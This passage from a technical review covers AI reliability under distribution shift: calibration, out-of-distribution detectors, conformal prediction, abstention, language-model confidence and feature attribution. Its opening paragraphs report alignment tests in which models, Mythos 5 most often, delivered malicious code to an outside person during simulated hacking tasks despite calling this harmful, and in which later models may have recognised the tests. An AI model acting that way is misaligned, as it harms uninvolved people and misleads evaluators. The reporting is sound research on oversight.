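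Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode for AISI with simulated tools. They started from the model's own summary of its work just before the attack and edited in facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even after 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 runs.

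This is a serious problem for any evaluation that consists of questions. Mythos 5 answered questions about harm correctly and then acted against its answers, so a high score would not have predicted its actions. Five of the other models in the replay showed a similar gap between answers and actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% or less for the other four, which include Anthropic's later models Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

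This apparent rapid progress may reflect better behaviour, or the later Anthropic models may be better at recognising tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in such a test in only 2% of runs, and the later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so it might have acted with more restraint if it had believed that real people were at risk.

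All of these scenarios were hacking exercises in which the models acted on their own instead of advising someone, so they provide no direct evidence that a model gives patients worse advice than it gives examiners. But the results weaken the assumption behind most testing that a model will treat a test case and an identical real case alike.

### Validating open-ended advice

Some critics think testing of this sort is the wrong approach for certain kinds of advice. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, argues that validation under expected conditions works reasonably well for a classifier that identifies enemy vehicles, because someone can check whether the object was a tank and retrain the model if it was not. But nobody can know in advance whether a plan or an assessment of enemy intent is right. People may still disagree afterwards, since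 the best available plan may fail and a plan that rests on a spurious correlation may succeed.

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) add a practical objection in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*. A tool with one narrow task is fairly easy to test, but an all-purpose assistant that identifies units, analyses intelligence and drafts plans has no clear boundary between the tasks its developers have validated and the rest. Its conversational style also encourages users to continue from validated tasks into unvalidated ones.

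Pfaff is too generous about classifiers. A classifier that passes validation can still fail at another hospital, as the X-ray networks did. Probasco and colleagues likewise note that a model that finds flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany.

The half about predictions is too pessimistic, at least as a general rule. One day's weather can't show whether a forecast of a 30% chance of record heat was right, but the Brier score can rank weather models by averaging over thousands of such forecasts. This requires many comparable cases with known outcomes, and military planning has few. Suppose one planning system leads to success in 60% of operations and another in 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, an army would need nearly 400 comparable operations with each system. It also couldn't observe how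 the plans it rejected would have turned out.

Pfaff is right that no realistic test could certify a model's war plans as good, but tests can show that some plans are bad. Staff can check a plan's factual claims, such as whether a bridge exists and whether there is enough fuel to reach it. They could also use the paired design of Chen and colleagues, which can work without anyone knowing the best plan. For example, if the only change to the briefing is that the bridge has been destroyed, a plan that still sends trucks across it is wrong. A system that failed such tests would be unfit to use, although passing many of them would not guarantee good plans.

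Pfaff proposes judging whether the whole team of people and machines fits its environment well enough to notice mistakes and adapt, and reassessing this after every round of decisions. This is sensible where mistakes do little harm and feedback is quick. Pfaff compares the team to a predator, which can survive without catching everything it chases. The comparison does not hold when one wrong decision kills people, because the feedback comes too late to save them.

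## Confidence scores and detection of unfamiliar inputs

Most classifiers give a probability with each answer, but that probability often does not fall when unfamiliar inputs make the model less accurate. If it reliably did, users would know when to disregard the answer, and the loss of accuracy would do much less harm. Researchers have tried to correct the probabilities, replace them with better warning signs, and determine when a system should decline to answer.

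### Calibration error

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. If a well-calibrated model makes 100 predictions with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are correct. The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

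Here n_b of the n predictions fall in bin b, acc_b is the share of them that are correct, and conf_b is their average confidence. In the pneumonia example, the model that follows the marker gives only two confidence levels, so two bins are enough.

| | Confidence | Training hospital: cases | Correct | New hospital: cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and marker agree | 98.7% | 770 | 98.7% | 500 | 80% |
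| Patch and marker conflict | 82.6% | 230 | 82.6% | 500 | 20% |
| ECE | | | 0 | | 0.41 |

At the new hospital, the gaps are 18.7 and 62.6 percentage points, and each applies to half of the cases, so the ECE is 0.41. The model's confidence exactly matched how often its cues were right in training, but the cues are right less often at this hospital.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. Half of the patients in this example have pneumonia, so a model that gave everyone a 50% chance of pneumonia would have an ECE of zero at both hospitals. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) therefore also reports the Brier score, which depends both on calibration and on how well a model separates patients who have pneumonia from those who don't.

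### Confidence far from the training data

A neural network classifier first computes a raw score z for each class. A formula called softmax then turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model's probabilities add up to 1 over the classes in the training data, so it cannot output "none of these". The probabilities depend only on the gaps between raw scores. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

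Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, become almost certain of their predictions when an input is extreme enough. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its raw scores are linear functions of the input. An input that moves outward in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to the distance, and the confidence approaches 100%. This happens in almost every direction, under a mild condition that ordinary training nearly always satisfies.

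The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness. Laboratory values have no such limit, so a result entered in the wrong unit and 1,000 times too high could make a network more confident instead of less. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a common fix for overconfidence, does not help, because the gap between them still grows with distance. Hein and colleagues had some success training networks to give low confidence on images of noise, which also lowered their confidence on unrelated photographs.

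### Calibration under shift

Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison of calibration under shift. They distorted ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each, then measured the ECE of an ordinary ResNet-50 and several alternatives. One was temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out data. Another was an ensemble, which averaged the probabilities from ten networks with different random starting weights.

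| Method | Median ECE over all distortions | ECE that a quarter of distortions exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method's calibration got worse as the distortions got stronger. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and slightly distorted images, but not under stronger shifts. On advertising-click records with some fields scrambled, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Ensembles did best in most tests, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. But on a mix of DNA from familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, fewer than 65% of the predictions that the best method made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

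*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image networks with three newer ones and found that the newer ones were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. On a later collection of similar photographs, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

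This improvement comes partly from two errors cancelling out. Suppose a model states 80% confidence when it is right 88% of the time, and a shift then lowers its accuracy to 80%, so that its confidence is now correct. If its developers had already raised its confidence to 88% to match its original accuracy, it would be eight points overconfident after the shift. Hekler and colleagues saw this effect in a network called EVA, where temperature scaling increased ECE by 0.034 on the most severe distortions.

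The newer pattern also depends on the network's training data. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 10,015 images of skin lesions and distorted the test images, calibration got worse as accuracy fell, even in the newer networks. They suggest that the good results on photographs come from pretraining on huge numbers of similar photographs. The same caution applies to *M-PFT* (2026), which reports an average ECE of only 0.039 for a vision-language model on four shifted versions of ImageNet, and 0.020 after fine-tuning with its own method. A hospital with an unusual scanner is in a situation more like the skin lesion experiment than these ImageNet tests.

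### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Developers can add a detector instead of correcting the probabilities. The detector computes a separate score for each input and flags the input as out-of-distribution if the score crosses a threshold. A hospital can also test whether its whole stream of patients has changed, but a detector has to score one case at a time.

The simplest detector flags an input when the highest class probability is low. The energy score uses the raw scores instead:

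$$E(x)=\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The energy score reflects the overall size of the raw scores, which softmax discards. Raw scores of 10 and 8 give the same 88% confidence as raw scores of 2 and 0, but the energy scores are 10.1 and 2.1 respectively. An input that matches no class well tends to have low raw scores overall, so a low energy score suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

Other detectors use the network's features, the numbers it computes just before the class scores. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the average of the nearest class, relative to the usual spread in each direction. A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the closest training examples.

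*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the AUROC of four of them for distinguishing images of classes not in ImageNet from ImageNet photographs.

| Detector | Hard unfamiliar images | Easy unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 | 0.74 |
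| Nearest neighbour | 0.71 | 0.90 |

No method scored best in every test. ASH had the highest scores among the detectors that need no retraining, 0.78 and 0.96, but on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, it scored only 0.75 and 0.78, while nearest neighbour scored 0.91 and 0.93.

These figures overstate how well the detectors would work in use. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) set detectors based on class scores to let 95% of familiar images through, and on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images also got through. In a batch of 10,000 images, 100 of them unfamiliar, such a detector would flag 495 familiar images and at most 40 unfamiliar ones, so at most about one flag in 13 would be correct.

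Ensembles can also be used to detect unfamiliar inputs, because networks trained from different starting points may disagree about them. But the networks can all learn the same shortcut and give the same wrong answer. Li and colleagues add that the networks' disagreement shrinks as the training data grow, even if all the new data are of the familiar kind. With unlimited data from one hospital, the networks would hardly disagree about anything, even patients elsewhere who were still unfamiliar.

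### What the detectors measure

Li and colleagues argue that these weaknesses have no simple fix. Class scores measure how uncertain the model is between known classes, and feature distances measure how unusual the features are, but neither directly measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537. *CORE* (2026) describes a similar weakness in maximum probability and energy, which cannot detect unfamiliar images that produce confident class scores.

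Detectors also commonly mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a model is rightly unsure which one to name. When Li and colleagues tested how well detectors based on class scores could tell these photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

Researchers estimated how much detectors could improve by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage a real detector doesn't have. Even this classifier made errors on the hard images, so the features lacked some of the information needed to tell the two apart. Pretraining a much larger network on images from the internet reduced this error, but slowly. Training a network to be uncertain about a sample of unfamiliar images improved detection in most tests, but it cut accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images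 by more than ten percentage points.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object to the goal of detecting unfamiliar inputs, because users mostly want to know whether a prediction is wrong. A network trained to tell apes from bears may correctly recognise an ape of a species that was not in its training data, and flagging that image does not help the user. Standard tests also penalise a detector for flagging a familiar image that the network gets wrong. When Jaeger and colleagues compared many methods on how well they caught actual errors under several kinds of shift, simply using the network's highest class probability as the confidence score did best overall.

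The finding has held up fairly well in medicine. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), no advanced method consistently beat using the model's maximum class probability as its confidence score. This baseline separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a benchmark on medical images under distribution shift in which no single score was best across settings.

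A model's maximum predicted probability can be a poor detector of unfamiliar inputs and still be one of the better detectors of mistakes. For an advisory system, catching mistakes matters more. The two tasks are the same when a patient's disease is missing from the model's list of diagnoses, because every prediction is then wrong.

The pneumonia example shows why concept shift is hard to detect from single cases. Every combination of patch and marker at the new hospital also occurs at the training hospital, so a detector that uses only these two features finds nothing unusual, even though half of the predictions are wrong. Real X-rays contain many other signs of where they came from, so a detector that uses those signs might flag every image from the new hospital, including those the model classifies correctly.

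Spurious features can also mislead detectors directly. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained on images of dogs on grass, foxes among autumn leaves and wolves in snow. A cat on grass is unfamiliar, but the detector would pass it because the grass makes the network confident that it is a dog. The detector would also flag a dog in snow, even though dogs are familiar, because the network has low confidence in that image.

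Their remedy is to find training images that the network's features put in the wrong class, such as dogs in snow, and treat these as separate groups within their own class. It then measures each new image's distance to the nearest group. On average across five datasets with strong spurious features, its AUROC was 4.7 points higher than the next-best method's. The remedy depends on the training data containing some exceptions, because if every dog stood on grass, there would be no second group to find.

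### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any model, even a badly calibrated one. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs labelled calibration cases that the model did not train on.

Suppose a hospital has 99 cases with known diagnoses. For each case, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means the model did badly. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with a 55% chance of pneumonia, 35% of heart failure and 10% of a blood clot gets a set containing pneumonia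 and heart failure.

The set is right if the new patient's score for the correct diagnosis is no higher than the threshold. Together with the 99 calibration scores, this makes 100 scores. If all 100 patients come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, assuming no ties. It is within the threshold whenever its rank is 90 or lower:

$$\Pr(\text{the set contains the correct diagnosis})=\frac{90}{100}=90\%$$

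With n calibration cases and an allowed miss rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

The proof holds even for a poor model, although the sets will be larger. But the 90% is an average over all patients. If a tenth of them are children, the sets could include the correct answer for 93% of adults and only 63% of children.

The step about ranks assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. Distribution shift can break this, and coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, can then fall with no visible sign. With the marker model, the threshold would almost certainly be 0.174, and each set would contain only the diagnosis that the marker indicates. Coverage would be 95% at the training hospital, which is above the target because many scores are tied. At the new hospital, coverage would be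 50%, but the sets would be the same size.

Real shifts can be milder. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025) calibrated vision-language models on one dataset with a 90% coverage target, then tested them on another. Average coverage was 92.8%, compared with 93.5% when the calibration and test data came from the same dataset. But calibrating on one general benchmark gave only 83% coverage on a medical question dataset. A hospital that relied on the average would expect about 7 in 100 prediction sets to miss the correct answer, when about 17 would.

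Weighted conformal prediction restores the guarantee under covariate shift. It gives each calibration case the importance weight Q(x)/P(x) and sets the threshold so that the cases scoring at or below it hold 90% of the total weight. The total includes the new patient's weight, which is treated as belonging to an infinitely high score. If the 99 calibration weights add up to 99 and the new patient has a weight of 50, that patient accounts for about a third of the total. No finite threshold can then reach 90%, so the set has to include every diagnosis. This is correct for a nearly unknown type of patient, but it doesn't help the doctor. The method needs accurate weights, and it fails if P(y | x) has changed, so it would not fix the marker model.

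Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the type of shift. It adjusts the allowed miss rate after each case:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here α is the target miss rate, err is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and γ of 0.01, a miss lowers the allowed miss rate by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger, and a correct set raises it by 0.1 points. These changes balance only if there are nine correct sets for every miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10% for any sequence of data.

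This method needs the right answer soon after each prediction. A weather service has it the next day, but a hospital may wait months to learn whether a tumour was malignant, and may never learn it for patients who had no biopsy. The guarantee also holds only over the long run. A system could miss the right answer far too often for a month after a shift and still meet the guarantee by producing needlessly large sets later.

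### Abstaining and handing over

A system can also leave a case to a person when its confidence is below a threshold. Researchers call the share of cases the system answers its "coverage", but that term is also used for conformal sets, so "share answered" is clearer here. Raising the threshold lowers the share answered and, if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence scores, also lowers the error rate among the answers. Jaeger and colleagues recommend comparing methods by this error rate, averaged over all thresholds.

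In the pneumonia example, a threshold of 90% would make the marker model abstain whenever the patch and marker conflict.

| | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if it answers every case | 5% | 50% |
| Share answered with the threshold | 77% | 50% |
| Errors among these answers | 1.3% | 20% |

Abstaining helps at both hospitals, because the model makes more of its errors when its confidence is lower. But a confidence threshold that holds errors to 1.3% at the training hospital lets through 15 times as many at the new one.

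What matters to patients is the error rate of the model and the doctor together. If doctors get 10% of cases wrong, including the ones handed to them, the combined rates are:

$$0.77\times 1.3\%+0.23\times 10\%\approx 3.3\%\qquad 0.50\times 20\%+0.50\times 10\%=15\%$$

The combination beats both the model and the doctors at the training hospital, but at the new hospital the doctors would do better without the model. The real figures could be worse, since the cases passed to doctors tend to be harder. Some systems learn when to defer by comparing the model's past errors with a person's, but those records also come from the old conditions.

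*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) found that confidence scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs were poor at choosing which cases to reject. Scores based on the margin, which is how far the top class is ahead of the others, did as well as or better than maximum probability, especially when the aim was a very low error rate.

Often no person can step in quickly enough when a robot is about to do something unsafe. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a robot arm to plug in a USB connector, with a separate recovery program that took over when a planned movement looked dangerous or when too little evidence supported the estimate of danger. The second trigger is useful because a risk estimate can be low simply for lack of data. Across their experiments, the robots had 13% to 57% fewer unsafe events than with an earlier method that also used a recovery program.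 However, the robot must learn to judge its evidence, and Shithil and Liu do not guarantee that it will avoid every safety violation.

### Language models' stated confidence

People can ask a language model how sure it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The table shows some of the Brier scores, where lower is better.

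| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guessing with 25% confidence | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports confidence equal to its chance of being right. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

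The Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration, which flatters accurate models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% for every question. Its actual score of 0.103 means that its confidence did carry some information about which answers were right. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 in the same way, so the volunteer's confidence was a good deal more informative. (This was one person, with internet access and a minute per question.)

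On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated a confidence of about 25%, which suggests that they can recognise some questions they cannot answer. But these questions are obviously unanswerable. ConfidenceBench does not test less obvious cases, such as a medical question that looks like one the model can answer but has one altered detail. The companies have since released newer models.

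Stated confidence is much less reliable in some other conditions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on exam questions in African languages. The models' stated confidence had a calibration error (ECE) of 0.561, compared with 0.429 for the probability they assigned internally to their chosen answers. In English, the two measures were about equally well calibrated. A user who judged stated confidence by the English results would therefore trust it too much in these languages.

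A model's internal signals may also reflect its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside several models that was almost unrelated to the internal signal behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the accuracy signal reduced calibration error.

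Developers can also train models to state better probabilities by rewarding confidence that matches the outcome. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that starts out stating nearly the same confidence every time rarely produces other values, so training has few chances to reward them. The paper proposes first fine-tuning the model to use a wider range of values.

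Accurate confidence scores prevent errors only if they affect what happens next. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a well-calibrated model can still give many avoidable wrong answers if it answers the same way whatever its confidence. For example, if a model gives a set of drug doses with 30% confidence and 30% of them are right, it is perfectly calibrated on those doses, but 70% of them are wrong.

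## Explanations that score each input's influence

A radiologist who reads that a model is 83% confident cannot tell from that figure whether the model relied on the lung or on the metal marker. Feature attribution is meant to show this by giving each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a laboratory value, a score for its influence on one output. For an image, the scores usually appear as a heat map, called a saliency map. The scores are useful only if they are faithful, meaning that they describe what actually produced the output. Faithfulness is hard to judge by eye because a heat map can look sensible even when the model does not work that way.

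### Gradients, LIME and Shapley values

The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ, where S is the model's score for a class. It measures how fast the score changes when feature xᵢ changes slightly and the other features stay the same. In the pneumonia example, the score is 1.39 times the patch plus 2.94 times the marker, so the gradients are 1.39 and 2.94 for every patient. They correctly show that the marker has about twice the influence of the patch.

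In a neural network the gradient varies from one input to another, and a feature that has already pushed the score as high as it will go can have a gradient near zero. Integrated gradients, a variant, therefore averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x̄, often an all-black image, to the real input:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

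Two other variants change the gradient in simpler ways. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and guided backpropagation drops negative values while computing the gradient.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes thousands of altered copies of the input, with random words deleted or random patches of the image greyed out, and runs the model f on each copy z. It then fits a simple weighted sum g to the results:

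$$\min_{g}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

The factor π gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω keeps the explanation short, for example by limiting the number of words. The weights in g are the attributions. If the model behaves in a complicated way even close to the input, no weighted sum will describe it well, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest also telling the user how well the sum fits.

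Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between this output and the model's average output. Let v(S) be the output to expect when only the features in the set S are known. Features join the set one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in v when it joins. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

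$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

F is the set of all features, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into a method called SHAP. They showed that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have three properties: the numbers account for the whole output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes to depend on it more.

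That result does not determine what v(S) should be. Most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so the software has to choose values for those inputs.

### Two accounts of one model

The conditional version of v(S) fills in unknown features from training cases that share the known values. The interventional version draws them from all training cases, whatever the known values are:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=E\big[f(x_S,X_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

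The two agree if the features vary independently. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example in which they disagree. A model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁. In the training data, the two inputs are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The table shows the case where both are 1.

| | Conditional | Interventional |
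|---|---|---|
| v, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v, only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| v, only x₂ known | 1 | 0.5 |
| v, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0.25 | 0 |

The versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. In the training data x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the conditional version expects an output of 1. The interventional version ignores that link and still expects 0.5. With two features there are two possible orders, so the value of x₂ is:

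$$\phi_2^{\text{cond}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0.5)+(1-1)\big]=0.25\qquad \phi_2^{\text{int}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.5-0.5)+(1-1)\big]=0$$

Now suppose that x₁ is a marker, x₂ is a cloudy patch in the lung, and a new hospital doesn't use the marker. A patient there has the patch but no marker, and the model outputs 0. A reader could have foreseen this from the interventional values, which gave all the credit to the marker. The conditional values gave half the credit to the patch, which suggested that the model relied on it too.

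Conditional Shapley values could not have provided that warning, because they depend only on the model's outputs for input combinations that occur in training. A model that outputs x₂, or the average of x₁ and x₂, gives the same outputs for all of those combinations, so its conditional values are also 0.25 and 0.25. The three models are another example of underspecification, since they would behave differently at the new hospital, and only the interventional values distinguish them.

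The interventional version has to run the model on combinations of inputs that never occurred. Some of these may be impossible in any setting, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, describes an unresolved dispute. Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost every use, while other researchers prefer the conditional one for managing financial risk, because unrealistic combinations can produce implausibly large attributions. For someone worried about distribution shift, though, combinations missing from the training data are the ones that matter.

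Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend both versions and argue that the choice depends on the purpose. In one test, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, which is therefore better for telling applicants what to change. In another test, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because it also gives credit to genes that the model did not use because they were redundant.

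This is a good answer as long as users know which version they have, and they can't tell from the name "SHAP". Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but proposed approximating them by assuming that features are independent, which gives the interventional version.

### Randomisation checks

A faithful saliency map should change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and comparing the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise their examples, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

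Plain gradients passed both checks, as did Grad-CAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random, so they could not have shown what the network had learned. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers randomised many layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost at once. The outline persisted partly because the method multiplies the gradient by the image, so the object's shape shows through regardless of the gradient. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures much like some of the maps.

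*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a method passes the check depends on the images. It used pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. So a method that fails on pictures of single objects may still be informative on others. Another repeat of the check, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that all the methods that leave the gradient calculation unmodified, including a version of SHAP, responded to random weights. Researchers still use the check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it is weak evidence that a map is accurate, since a map can depend on the model and still misdescribe it.

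### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal spurious correlations that users don't already know about, the use that matters most under distribution shift. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images, which were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. Adding the same feature to a new image switched a "spurious" model's answer to that class more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for a "normal" model.

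The researchers compared maps on a scale where 1 means identical and random images score close to 0. On hand X-rays with the tag, maps from the spurious models scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Maps from the normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it. On images without the tag, the maps did not reveal the problem. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. In a related experiment with 200 people, those not told about possible shortcuts did not clearly reject the spurious models with any type of explanation.

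Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. They trained a classifier, in place of a human viewer, to tell heat maps of spurious models from those of normal ones. On images of simple shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time for models it had not seen before, compared with 50% for guessing. The maps therefore contained information about the shortcut, often in a form that people could not see.

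However, the classifier learned from 70 models known to use the shortcut and 70 known not to. A hospital that could assemble such a collection would already know the shortcut. The result is a reason to look for better ways to read heat maps, but it does not show that anyone can yet use heat maps to find an unsuspected shortcut.

### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output over a set of baseline cases. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect.

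Completeness alone can make an attribution misleading about how a model behaves near a given input. Suppose a model predicts risk from temperature alone. It gives a patient at 38°C a risk of 30%, and that risk would rise steeply if the temperature were slightly higher. If the average risk over the baseline patients is also 30%, completeness requires the attribution for temperature to be zero, even though the model uses nothing else. If a developer then lowers the predicted risk for patients with normal temperatures until the average is 10%, the attribution becomes 20 percentage points, although the model behaves as before around 38°C.

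The theorem generalises this. For any behaviour of the model near a given input, and any attribution, there is a model with both, as long as the type of model is flexible enough, which most neural networks are. Consider someone who uses the attribution to decide whether the output really depends on a feature near that input. Over the worst models of this type, their test satisfies:

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

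The theorem shows that the methods it covers do no better than a coin flip in the worst case, but they might do better on ordinary trained networks. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested how well attribution methods predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

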